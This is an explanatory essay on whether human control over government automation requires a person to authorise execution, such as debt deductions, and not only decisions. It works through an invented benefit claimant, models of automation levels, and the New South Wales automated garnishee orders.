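# Why putting human control first is held to rule out automated execution in government

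## What are the decision stage and the execution stage?

Government agencies use software for a growing share of their casework. Programs assess income tax, grant child benefit, issue driving permits and search for people who may have been overpaid. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, cites a Swedish National Audit Office estimate that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automatic.

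When human control comes before speed or cost, one rule for dividing the work is that a machine may analyse a case and propose or even reach a decision, but a person must put that decision into effect. The rule has no founding text. It draws on research on algorithmic regulation (the use of software to steer behaviour or manage risk), human factors (the study of how people work with machines), administrative law, and the debate about human control over weapons. A contrary view is that execution is the safer stage to automate. Both views depend on where deciding stops and executing starts, and that boundary is less clear than it seems.

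### One overpayment, step by step

Marta, an invented claimant, works part time and draws a benefit worth up to 800 euros a month. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns above 200. In March she declares earnings of 400 euros, so the agency pays her 700.

In May a program compares the agency's records with those of the tax authority, a step called data matching. Marta's employer reported paying her 1,000 euros in March, and the program flags the mismatch. A second program analyses the flagged case. On earnings of 1,000 euros her benefit would have been 400, so the agency seems to have paid her 300 too much. But 600 of the 1,000 euros was February's pay, which arrived late and which Marta had already declared in February. Neither database shows this. The next step is a finding that Marta owes the agency 300 euros. The program may propose that finding to an official or simply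 record it.

So far Marta has lost nothing and may not know that the case exists. Then a person or a system decides that the agency will deduct the money from her June benefit. The payment system subtracts 300 euros from 700 and writes the result into the file that goes to the bank. On the first of June, Marta receives 400 euros.

In the *decision stage*, an official or a program proposes or reaches a conclusion about a case, before that conclusion has any effect on the person concerned. For Marta, this stage includes the matching and the analysis and ends with the finding of a debt. The *execution stage* puts the conclusion into effect, which in her case means the deduction. In other cases it might mean a payment, the end of a benefit, a seizure of money from a bank account or the cancellation of a licence.

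Execution has two parts. *Authorising execution* means deciding that the finding should now take effect, so that Marta's June payment will be smaller. *Performing execution* is the mechanical work of subtracting the amount and sending the file. The rule against automated execution applies only to authorising, so an official can authorise the deduction and leave all of the performing to a computer.

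Authorisation can also be general. Suppose a manager ordered some years ago that the payment system recover every debt under 500 euros from the next payment. The manager authorised a whole class of deductions, and the program applies that order to Marta without anyone authorising her deduction in particular. The deduction may follow the finding within a second, although the agency could still put a stop between them.

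Letters can belong to either stage, depending on what they do. If the agency writes to ask Marta about her wages in March, the case is still at the decision stage, but a letter that makes the 300 euros legally due belongs to execution because it changes her position before any money moves. Some official rules already treat execution separately. One of the codes of good administration that Røhl reprints has a separate article requiring authorities to give people a reasonable time to comply, except in urgent cases, and to tell them the procedure and the reasons.

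The rule uses "execution" in a narrow sense, to mean giving effect to one decision about one person. The word also has a wider sense, in which the executive branch executes the law. In that sense, everything a benefit agency does, including the data match, is execution because it carries out a statute. A ban on automating execution in the wider sense would exclude software from administration altogether.

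### Four models of who does what

The model that most clearly includes execution comes from human factors research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Marta's case fits these stages closely. The data match is the first stage, the calculation is the second, the finding of a debt is the third, and the deduction is the fourth. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An agency could automate the match completely, leave the finding to an official and let the payment system make the deduction.

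This model treats authorising as part of the level of automation, not as a separate stage. At level 5 of the detailed scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and goes ahead if they don't. In Marta's case, a level 5 deduction waits for an official's click, while a level 6 deduction goes through on Friday unless the official stops it.

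The legal scholar John Danaher proposed a finer grid in 2015, on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. It covers what Danaher calls algocratic procedures, meaning public decision procedures in which an algorithm plays a part. The grid has four tasks:

- sensing, or collecting data
- processing, or organising the data into useful patterns and combining them with goals
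- acting, or implementing plans
- learning from past behaviour

Each task can be done by humans alone (1), by humans and an algorithm together (2), by an algorithm under human supervision (3), or by an algorithm without any human control (4). A procedure is written as four of these numbers in square brackets, in the order of the tasks. A wholly human procedure is [1, 1, 1, 1], and one with no human control is [4, 4, 4, 4]. Four choices for each of four tasks give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible procedures in any one domain, such as tax or planning.

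In Marta's case, the data match is sensing, the analysis is processing, and the deduction is clearly acting, since it implements a plan. The finding of a debt is harder to classify. In Danaher's example of a tax agency, acting also includes carrying out the audit and concluding whether the taxpayer owes more. On that reading, the finding of a debt is acting too.

Two agencies could both automate the matching and the analysis and leave the learning to people. In one, an official determines the debt and the payment system then collects it automatically. In the other, a program determines the debt and an official decides whether to collect it. Both get the code [4, 4, 2, 1] because humans and machines share the acting, but the rule about execution would allow only the second. This ambiguity matters when reading Danaher's description of automated implementation as the taking over of "drudge work".

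The two stages can merge completely, as in an example Danaher takes from Luke Dormehl's book *The Formula*. A facial recognition program at the Massachusetts registry of motor vehicles searched the stored photographs for faces that looked too similar. When it found a pair, it automatically issued a letter revoking the matching drivers' licences, with no separate step between the match and the revocation.

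Karen Yeung, writing in *Regulation & Governance*, treats algorithmic regulation as a cybernetic process, a feedback loop that sets a standard, checks behaviour against it and corrects what departs from it. Each of these three stages has two options, which gives eight forms of algorithmic regulation. The standard is fixed or adaptive, and the monitoring uses historic data or predictions. At the last stage, sanction and behavioural change, the system either executes automatically or works as a recommender and leaves that step to someone else.

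Marta's agency applies a fixed standard, the earnings rule, to historic data. If the program makes the deduction itself, that is automatic execution; if it proposes the deduction to an official, it is a recommender system. Finding a debt is not a separate stage, so the program counts as a recommender system whether the official reworks the whole case or reads the screen and agrees.

Røhl built a scale specifically for administrative decisions. Its six ideal types range from almost no automation to systems whose rules come from data. Marta's case could fall under any of the six types.

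| Type in Røhl's scale | What the software does in Marta's case | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | Supplies a word processor | Compares the records, finds the debt, orders the deduction |
| B. Acquisition and presentation of data | Shows the declared 400 euros beside the reported 1,000 | Works out what the mismatch means and decides |
| C. Suggested procedural steps | Also prompts the official to ask Marta for an explanation | Follows or skips the prompt and decides |
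| D. Supported decisions | Proposes the finding that she owes 300 euros | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| E. Automated decisions | Finds the debt under fixed, explicit rules and deducts it | Nothing beforehand; may review it later |
| F. Autonomous decisions | Does the same under rules drawn from patterns in data, which may keep changing | Nothing beforehand; may review it later |

The step from D to E is the important one for execution. Røhl writes that in types E and F, agencies rely on the technology to "make and implement" decisions without prior assessment by an official. These types pair making a decision with implementing it, and the scale has no type for a program that reaches the finding on its own while an official decides whether it takes effect, which is one of the arrangements the rule permits. This may be because Røhl draws on Herbert Simon's 1960 account of decision-making,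 whose phases are intelligence (gathering what bears on the decision), design (working out options) and choice. That account ends at the choice and doesn't cover execution.

Røhl classifies what officials do in practice, whatever the designers intended. If officials accept every proposed debt without assessing it, the practice counts as type E, even when the software requires a click. A single authority can also use different degrees of automation for different cases. In a Swedish study of driving licence permits that Røhl cites, staff handled 5% of cases manually and 41% with partial automation, and the other 54% were fully automated.

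### In the loop and on the loop

People often describe these arrangements loosely as having a human "in" or "on" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" can mean a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial picture with a causal test. A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

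The test sharply separates levels 5 and 6 of the older scale, although they look similar. A human is in the loop at level 5, where a deduction needs approval, but on the loop at level 6, where it goes ahead unless someone vetoes it.

Whether an official is in the loop depends on whether the deduction needs their signature to go through, not on how much thought they give it. For Baum and Laux, the endorsement remains a gate "however routine". An official who signs four hundred deductions a day without opening a file is therefore in the loop, while a colleague who studies each one closely, but whose agreement the system does not need, is on the loop. When that colleague lets Marta's deduction pass, the outcome is the same as if nobody had looked. In Baum and Laux's account, the watching still matters because the colleague would have stopped a deduction that was visibly wrong.

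A *human approval step* is a gate that nothing can pass unless an official acts. Whether a process counts as having a human in the loop depends on where it is taken to start and end. Suppose an official must approve the finding of a debt, after which the deduction follows automatically. There is a human in the loop if the process runs from data match to bank file, but not if it is only the deduction, starting from a recorded debt. An agency that says its system has a human in the loop therefore tells us little unless it names the stage.

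People on the loop can also act at different times. A supervisor who goes through the queue each evening, before the file leaves for the bank, can still save Marta's June payment. Baum and Laux call this synchronous control, because the intervention can come before the output takes effect. An auditor who reviews last month's deductions is too late to help Marta but can change how the system treats later cases, so this control is asynchronous. Anticipatory control consists of limits that someone sets in advance and can revise. A manager who caps deductions at a tenth of any payment would cut Marta's deduction from 300 euros to 70 without looking at her case. The standing order to recover small debts is also anticipatory control, as long as someone can revise it in light of how the system behaves.

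Røhl found no instances of human-on-the-loop arrangements in the literature on administrative decisions, and so left them out of the six types. A deduction with a veto period therefore has no obvious place on that scale.

### Meaningful human control

Baum and Laux describe where a person stands in a process, which doesn't settle whether the person controls the result in a sense that makes anyone responsible for it. That stronger condition is usually called *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that humans must stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of the phrase that they meant to apply beyond weapons, including to automated decision-making.

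Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. A person in the loop may influence a part of the causal chain other than the one that matters morally, or may have too little information or no real options. They take a better criterion from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street but still be unable to do it, because the mechanism does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and call them tracking and tracing.

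*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were otherwise. The system must find a debt if Marta owes money and find none if she doesn't. A system can do well on most cases and still fail this test. Their example is an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. The program at Marta's agency has a similar fault. It goes by the month in which wages arrived, which is usually the month in which the person earned them, but in her case was not.

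Tracking moral reasons works the same way. If the agency holds that it should not recover a debt when doing so would leave someone unable to pay the rent, the system should behave differently in such cases. The reasons can be those of the official at the keyboard or of designers, policy-makers or legislators, provided they are the relevant ones. People can disagree about which reasons are relevant.

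*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who properly understood both what the system could do and that others could hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not have been in control at the final moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash comes, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving. Marta's smaller payment might trace to the official who approved it, the manager who issued the standing order, or the designer who chose to match by payment date. It does not trace to any of them in the required sense if the official could not see where the 1,000 euros came from, the manager did not know how the matching worked, and the designer did not know that anyone would deduct money based on the matches.

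Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control. Neither includes an approval step. Meeting both conditions does not make a system good, since people can fully control a system that serves a bad purpose.

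## Why would human control rule out automating execution rather than decision?

Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, doesn't require a person at any particular point in a process. The rule against automated execution requires a person at every execution, so it needs separate justification. At least five arguments for it have been made by different authors, most of whom were writing about something else. Several of these arguments support only a weaker requirement.

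### A wrong decision harms nobody until it takes effect

A wrong finding does harm only when it takes effect. If the program wrongly finds that Marta owes 300 euros, she keeps her money until the finding is carried out. An official who checks the finding just before then can prevent harm, provided the official can recognise at least some wrong findings and has the power to stop them. A later check can only repair the harm, and an earlier one can miss errors introduced afterwards.

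Dutch traffic fines show a process without such a person. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how a police officer could once let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a court made the final decision. After the Netherlands moved traffic offences into administrative law in 1990, a camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency's computers generated and sent the fine. An official considered the circumstances only if the driver appealed, after the agency had imposed the fine.

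An unexecuted finding can still cause harm. In the Netherlands, a tax assessment determines both what a person owes and their official income. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) explain in *Automated Discretion* that the income figure goes into a national database, which other agencies consult when they run means-tested schemes. If Marta's agency shared its finding in the same way, she could lose a rent supplement elsewhere before anyone deducted a cent. Sharing the finding would then be part of execution, because it changes her position. An agency that wants human review before every effect therefore has to review its data exports as well as its payments.

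The argument also gives a good reason to require human approval before a deduction or a seizure, but little reason to require it before a payment. When a program correctly finds that an applicant should receive 400 euros, the applicant suffers until the money is paid, and an approval queue makes the wait longer.

### Some effects are hard to undo

Before execution, an agency can withdraw a finding by striking it from the file. Afterwards it has to restore the person's position, and how fully, quickly and cheaply it can do so varies greatly. The state can refund a fine, for example, but can't give back a year in prison. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, where action means carrying out the sentence or administrative measure. Its examples of action range from delivering a ticket to imprisonment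 and the death penalty.

Even money is hard to restore fully. If the agency repays Marta's 300 euros in August, she may already have missed her rent in June and paid a late fee in July. Records are also hard to correct. The law often corrects errors retroactively, but Zouridis and colleagues report that most IT systems handle this badly. In the Dutch systems they describe, a decision might enter the records as a two-digit code. If the agency later retracted the decision, nobody could delete the code, and the only technical option was to add a note saying that it was inaccurate. By then other agencies might have acted on the code, so a full correction would have to undo the error's effects at each of them.

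Some mistakes are inevitable, and mistakes do more harm the harder they are to undo, so it makes sense to use scarce human attention just before the step that is hardest to reverse, which is often execution. This argument is strong for a decision to end someone's only income but weak for a deduction that the agency could refund the next day with interest. Its strength also depends on whose losses count, since 300 euros is negligible to the agency but perhaps a month's food for Marta.

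Someone also has to notice an error before it can be reversed. According to Zouridis and colleagues, highly automated agencies expect citizens to report mistakes in their data, and the procedure for correcting them doesn't always work. So an effect that is easy to reverse in principle can still last for years.

### An objection needs time

Only Marta knows that 600 of the 1,000 euros were February's wages. She can tell the agency this if it writes to her in May and waits three weeks before deducting anything. But if the deduction follows the finding within a second, she learns of the problem when her June payment arrives. People affected by a decision often know facts that the agency doesn't, and those facts can prevent harm only if the agency hears them before it acts.

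Some legal theorists think that delay is part of what makes law tolerable. *Computational legalism*, from the COHUBICOL research project on law and computation, contrasts code with a legal system built around "delay, flexible interpretation, and ex post remediation" (putting things right afterwards). Because code takes effect at once and is less flexible than a legal rule, it can be both more powerful and less adaptable. Diver's thesis *Digisprudence* (2019) lists delay, oversight and the possibility of contesting the outcome among the features that code must offer to regulate people legitimately.

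On its own, though, this argument supports only a pause, which software can provide. A program could send Marta a letter, wait three weeks and deduct the money if she didn't reply. An official would be needed only if she replied, because someone with the power to act on her explanation must weigh it. This protects people who open their post and can write a clear letter. It does little for anyone else, whereas an official who had to approve every case would at least have a chance of noticing them.

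The pause can also come before the finding, rather than between the finding and its effect. The Dutch tax authority fills in returns with the data it holds and lets taxpayers correct the figures before its computer reaches a decision. With Dutch child benefit, by contrast, the computer changes the amount when a child turns 6 or 12, and parents don't see the underlying decision unless they ask for it.

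### Someone has to have chosen the effect

The argument from responsibility is more philosophical, and it comes closest to explaining why execution should differ in kind from decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat automation as delegation from a human to an artificial agent. A person can delegate cognitive tasks, such as working out whether the agency overpaid Marta, executive tasks, such as taking the money back, or both. Cognitive tasks depend on epistemic reasons, which are grounds for drawing a conclusion (such as the employer's wage report). Executive tasks depend on practical reasons, which are grounds for making a choice.

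A debt of 300 euros gives a public body a reason to recover the money, but it doesn't determine whether to take it all in June, spread it over ten months, or leave it alone because the debtor would miss her rent. Taking the money is therefore a further choice, even when the finding that she owes it is correct. If a public body must be able to answer for its choices, and only people can answer for them, then a person must make this one.

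Loi and Spielkamp hold that accountability requires someone who is responsible, can give reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, and can face sanctions. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that software can't meet the last of these conditions. Discipline works on officials because they mind losing their rank, income or liberty. A program may respond to penalties, but its developers or operators can remove that response or wipe the memory behind it. When people treat the program as the responsible party, the result is what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility is lost.

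So far this shows that some person must have chosen the effect. It doesn't show that the choice must happen case by case at an approval step, and Loi and Spielkamp don't claim that it must. In what they call ideal delegation, a person can hand over both kinds of task and keep full moral and causal responsibility. The person must control their own actions directly, have a reasonable guarantee that the machine merely carries out their will, and be fully aware that relying on the machine for cognitive work changes their own beliefs and perhaps their values. Loi and Spielkamp think that this rarely happens, and they describe three ways in which delegation goes wrong:

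- **Distributed responsibility.** A human resources employee uses a program that rates job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for everyone, have not trained her in its limits, and leave her little time for anything else. Much of the responsibility for a bad hire lies with them, and it becomes hard to say who should answer for it.
- **Externally induced acceptance.** Somebody else has built the system to serve goals that conflict with the user's, and the user goes along because the alternatives are worse. Their example is a social network designed to keep people staring at their screens, which a woman uses because all her friends do.
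- **Acceptance through ignorance.** The user doesn't understand what the system is doing. A man on a dating app unknowingly takes part in an experiment that gives him the match the app rates lowest, and she turns out to be right for him. He is better off, but he controlled nothing.

An official who approves Marta's deduction could fail in all three ways at once. The official's manager might want four hundred approvals a day, the supplier might have tuned the program to maximise recoveries, and the official might not have been told that the program goes by payment date. If Marta asks why the agency took her money, the official can truthfully say that the system showed a debt. In their example of a human resources employee, Loi and Spielkamp say that such reasons shouldn't satisfy a reasonable person, even if they are sincere. An approval step gives someone the chance to choose the effect knowingly,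 but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

### One faulty rule can reach thousands of people

Officials make mistakes too, but they make different ones, and an official who misreads pay dates gets only their own cases wrong. A program makes the same mistake in every case that fits the pattern. Zouridis and colleagues say the computer decides about 90% of the 11 million Dutch income tax returns each year, or about 9.9 million. A fault affecting one in a thousand of those would produce about 9,900 wrong assessments.

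How an agency carries out its decisions determines how many people such a fault hurts before anyone finds it. Suppose Marta's agency flags 50,000 mismatches and one in fifty involves late wages like hers, so 1,000 people have a false debt. If the payment system makes every deduction on the first of June, all 1,000 lose money that day. If the agency instead releases 500 cases and waits a month, about ten people lose money, and their complaints arrive while it can still spare the other 990. The failed debt-recovery systems in Australia and Michigan show how widely an error can spread without such a delay.

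An automated system can apply the law wrongly even when its code has no bugs, because its designers may have misread the law. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the Dutch student finance system had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and that an administrative court rejected their reading of the law. A single official who misread the same rule would have affected far fewer students.

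This is a good argument for a check between adopting a new rule and applying it to many people at once, but it leaves open whether an official has to approve each execution. A staged release, a random sample or a daily cap might work better, because an official who sees one file at a time could approve all 1,000 false debts without noticing what they have in common. Someone would have to look at the whole batch to catch this error.

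Much of the case so far assumes that the program makes mistakes. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, separate the problems of AI systems that fail from those of systems that work "too well" and treat people in a cold, standardised way. They think the two call for different remedies, which sometimes conflict. If Marta's program never made a mistake, there would be no wrong findings to stop, no errors to reverse and no faults to contain. The argument from responsibility would still apply, because somebody would still have to choose to take money from a person who really owed it.

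### The case for keeping people at the decision

The contrary view holds that the rule protects the less important stage. In the IEET post that introduced the four-number grid, Danaher compares two systems. In a [1, 3, 1, 3] system, people collect the data and carry out the plans, while algorithms under human supervision do the analysis and the learning. A [3, 1, 3, 1] system reverses these roles. Danaher would be "much more concerned" about the first because the algorithm takes over the main cognitive parts of the process, which can make the process harder for people to understand and control.

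Marta would probably agree. In a [1, 3, 1, 3] agency, a clerk types in her wages, a program calculates that she owes 300 euros, and another clerk processes the deduction. In a [3, 1, 3, 1] agency, a program gathers the wage records and an official has to work out what the mismatch means. The official might wonder about late pay and call her. Once a person has thought the case through, it seems to matter little whether a computer or a clerk sends the file to the bank.

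The comparison doesn't show what Danaher would think of execution without supervision, because both systems keep their algorithms supervised. It also doesn't isolate execution. A [3, 1, 3, 1] system automates data collection as well as acting, and someone could find it reassuring for either reason.

The history of the Dutch student grants office is stronger evidence for the contrary view than the grid is. Bovens and Zouridis trace the office from the 1960s, when officials decided who was gifted and poor enough for a grant, through several rounds of computerisation. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer had decided. The rule about execution would put officials in the same position. A new law in 1986 spelled out the assessment in detail, and after that staff typed in the students' forms and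 the computer decided without them. The office arguably lost a human approval step that year, but it is hard to see what control it lost.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion moved to the people who design the systems. They call the result a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which nobody routinely handles individual cases and the important choices are built into the software. Designers decide how to define a vague term and which databases to link, and these choices can shape policy as much as officials' habits once did.

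An official at the end of the process can't get this discretion back. She can refuse Marta's deduction, but she can't change the program's definition of monthly earnings from wages received to wages earned. She may not be able to find the definition. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, decades of additions had made the decision rules almost impossible to trace, and IT experts couldn't separate them from the rest of the process. Software also selects which cases reach an official, using criteria that somebody else designed.

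If designers hold the power, it seems sensible to control them. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament review how agencies turn laws into code, and that agencies publish their decision trees. But they also propose hardship clauses, which let a citizen point to circumstances that the algorithm doesn't cover. Such a clause requires someone who can depart from the rule.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, explain why control over design isn't enough. Designers work with general rules before any real case arises, and they can't foresee every case. The person who takes the decision has what Aristotle called practical wisdom, built up from exceptions and borderline cases, and can't pass all of it on to a designer in advance. In the paper's running example, someone who plans delivery routes by hand usually leaves some slack,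 which drivers use to adapt. An algorithm that minimises distance removes that slack, perhaps without anyone intending it. This supports having an experienced person present when the system is used, since an approver who has never dealt with a claimant has little practical wisdom to contribute.

Hartzog and colleagues propose conserving inefficiency, which means that an agency that automates one part of a process should preserve human involvement, or some other friction, in another. Legislators wrote many laws expecting enforcement to be patchy and sometimes lenient, so perfect enforcement makes those laws harsher than intended. An agency that automated Marta's deduction could comply by having an official investigate the mismatch. Under this principle, the rule against automating execution is one acceptable arrangement among several.

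### Whose will does the citizen depend on?

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, also make a case against having the official at all. They start from the neo-republican theory of freedom, which they take mainly from Philip Pettit. On this theory, a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that someone never does. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master. Officials with discretion hold this kind of power over citizens, but software doesn't because it has no will, so citizens don't have to win its favor or worry about its mood.

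Bovens and Zouridis report that officials in the old student grants office sometimes gave women smaller grants on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. Once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if software only passes on the will of whoever commissioned it, its criteria are fixed in advance and nobody adjusts them for each person. They accept that this isn't enough for full freedom. They also want the people's representatives, or their delegates, to introduce the system, citizens to be able to contest its results, and the system to weigh only factors that all can accept. A human appeal would bring some discretion back, but they think automating the initial decision still helps, because that decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. The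 argument about preventing harm relies on much the same premise, but Sparks and Jayaram use it to keep officials out of the initial decision, where the rule would place one.

Sparks and Jayaram also have doubts. They suspect that most people would feel uneasy about a machine sentencing them to prison, even justly, and they think this is because there would be no one to blame. Citizens can resent an official, and the official can feel that resentment, which gives citizens a little influence over how the law treats them. A program can't feel that resentment, and its designers are far enough away to say that they couldn't have foreseen the case. They add that a bureaucrat whose rules leave no room for choice is also a poor target for blame.

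This last remark creates a dilemma for the approval step. If the official may refuse Marta's deduction on grounds of hardship, Marta depends on the official's goodwill, which is what the neo-republican objects to. If the official must approve whenever the finding is formally in order, the step adds no new choice and nobody new for Marta to hold responsible. Letting the official depart from the rule only in the citizen's favour reduces the dependence but does not remove it, because a claimant who hopes for mercy still has reason to be deferential. Written criteria for hardship, with a duty to give reasons, would probably reduce it more.

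Some neo-republicans would reject the premise. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke, who holds that a system can dominate people by giving some of them a lower standing, with no individual will behind it. On that view, an automated agency could dominate Marta. Zalnieriute, in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, looks at several countries and concludes that automation can both strengthen and weaken the values behind the rule of law. The literature review *Digital discretion* suggests that moving discretion into computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The gain in equal treatment seems real, and the student grants office shows why people wanted it. That gain is a much stronger argument against giving officials a broad power to approve or refuse than against giving them a duty to check for error.

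### What the definition settles

Defining human control precisely settles part of the dispute. If it means that no decision takes effect on anyone unless a person has authorised that effect, then the rule against automated execution without authorisation follows from the definition. A system that deducts money without authorisation is not under human control, whatever its error rate. A program that finds a debt can be under human control, because a finding has no effect yet, and so can a payment system that only carries out what an official has authorised.

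However, the definition needs independent support. If human control instead meant that only a person may judge another person's case, equally valid reasoning would ban automated decisions and allow automated execution. The arguments about prevention, reversal, objection, responsibility and repetition are reasons to prefer the first definition, but adopting it doesn't make those arguments any stronger.

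Still, the definition shows where the two sides really disagree. In each row below, a machine performs the deduction.

| Who finds the debt | What authorises the deduction | Does the rule allow it? | Does Danaher's worry apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official | The same official, who knows that the deduction will follow | Yes | No |
| A program | An official, for Marta's case | Yes | Yes |
| A program | A manager's standing order | Only if a general order counts | Yes |
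| An official, for the file only | Nothing; a new data link sets it off | No | Hardly |

The first row is not in dispute. The official's signature both settles the finding and authorises the effect, leaving the machine only the drudgery that Danaher was happy to automate. The situation in the last row could easily arise when agencies reuse each other's data. An official records something for one purpose, a developer later connects two systems, and the record begins to cost people money without anyone having decided that it should. The rule excludes this, though a concern for human judgement alone would not.

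It is hard to say whether a standing order should count as authorisation. According to Zouridis and colleagues, a minister or senior manager must formally approve every new application before an agency can use it. If that approval authorises every deduction the application makes, then almost all automated execution is authorised and the rule forbids almost nothing. If a general order never counts, an official must approve each child benefit payment, which few people would want. Loi and Spielkamp's account of ideal delegation suggests a middle position, although they don't draw it themselves. Such delegation requires a reasonable guarantee that the machine merely carries out the person's will. A standing order could therefore count as authorisation if the manager has good grounds for thinking that the system will do only what the manager would have chosen in each case. An order to pay a fixed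 benefit when a registry records a birth might pass this test. The order to recover small debts from Marta and others would not, because the manager didn't know that the program used the payment date.

### Controlling a judgement that someone else formed

The disagreement remains in the second row, where a program finds the debt and an official authorises the deduction. This satisfies the rule, but whether the official controls the deduction depends on whether a person can control an outcome without having formed the judgement behind it.

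People can sometimes oversee work that they haven't done and couldn't do, as heads of department do when they sign it off. Schmitz and Bryson build on this by separating understanding how a system works inside from checking whether it works, which they call functional evaluation. If a program highlights the points on which two documents conflict, an official can read both and see whether it found the right ones, without knowing anything about the model. They think this kind of check is always possible in a bureaucracy, as long as laws go in and intelligible results come out, but agencies have to design for it. Where they don't, the overseer risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they had no real means of controlling.

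Marta's case is harder than the two documents. The official can confirm that the program subtracted correctly, but the mistake comes from a fact that is in neither database. To find it, the official would have to ask Marta or her employer, which would mean redoing part of the decision stage. An approval step seems to give control roughly to the extent that the official can reopen the decision, which requires time, access to information the program didn't have, and the authority to refuse.

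Partial automation could even be worse than full automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case. Most errors occurred where the system gave officials incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis infer that, for a state under the rule of law, an office where people work through a screen may be worse than both the old street-level office and the fully automated one.

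Functional evaluation also works better for systems than for single cases. An official who tests the program on a thousand old files and finds that it was right in 980 of them has good reason to trust it, but she can't tell from the test whether it is right in Marta's case.

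## What happened when governments automated execution?

Marta is invented, but governments have let software take money or withhold food from real people without an official making the decision. The most useful case comes from New South Wales, Australia, where the state's debt agency ran a fully automatic system for three years and then placed an official just before the final step. That change comes close to a test of the rule.

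### Bank accounts in New South Wales

A garnishee order requires someone who owes a debtor money to pay the creditor instead. A bank owes its customers their balances, so an order to a bank takes money out of the debtor's account. Only courts could once make these orders, but since 1998 New South Wales's tax and debt agency, now called Revenue NSW, has been able to make them to collect unpaid fines. It issued 6,905 in the financial year 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18. The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about state agencies, gives these figures in *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report to parliament.

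The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), an earlier case study, includes a statement of facts, prepared jointly with the agency, that describes the system as it ran from January 2016. One program held the record of each fine. If a person still had not paid after notices and restrictions on their driving licence or car registration, a second program applied more than 130 rules to choose the next step. The rules favoured bank orders, which were very cheap to issue and tended to bring in money. Each night the system sent the four largest banks a file with thousands of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. Each bank looked for a matching account and paid the debt from it, or as much of the debt as the account held. If the account held too little, the system could try again after 14 days.

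The agency had automated every stage, including authorisation. Staff sometimes corrected faulty data near the start, but nobody decided that a particular order should go out. Before issuing an order, the agency had usually sent at least three notices, each warning of further enforcement. It sent nothing about the order itself, before or after, and people typically found out when they noticed money was missing.

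Some people learned of an order at a supermarket checkout, or when they tried to buy a ticket home. Many complaints were about orders emptying accounts, including accounts that held only welfare payments, rather than about the fine itself. Complaints to the Ombudsman about garnishee orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. It is harder to say how many people the system harmed. In 2018–19 the agency made more than 1.6 million orders against about 237,548 people, because the program tried one bank after another, and many of those orders found no account or no money.

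### The official and the green lights

In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that the agency get outside legal advice on whether it could automate the orders. The agency did not get any. Instead, in March 2019 it added a person to the process, which it believed removed any legal doubt.

From then on, the program produced one report a day covering everyone it had selected. The report showed a traffic light for each of 27 criteria. Eleven were conditions that everybody on the list had to meet, such as being an adult, and sixteen were grounds for leaving somebody out, such as bankruptcy or death. If every light was green, an officer approved the whole list and the file went to the banks. The officer did not have to review each person, and normally checked the lights without opening individual files. On 23 March 2020 the list had 7,386 people, so reviewing all of them in a seven-and-a-half-hour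 day would have allowed less than four seconds for each.

The lights were also nearly always green, because the program had already applied the same criteria when it built the list. A red light could reveal a coding error or a mismatch between two sets of rules, but not that the rules themselves were harsh or unlawful.

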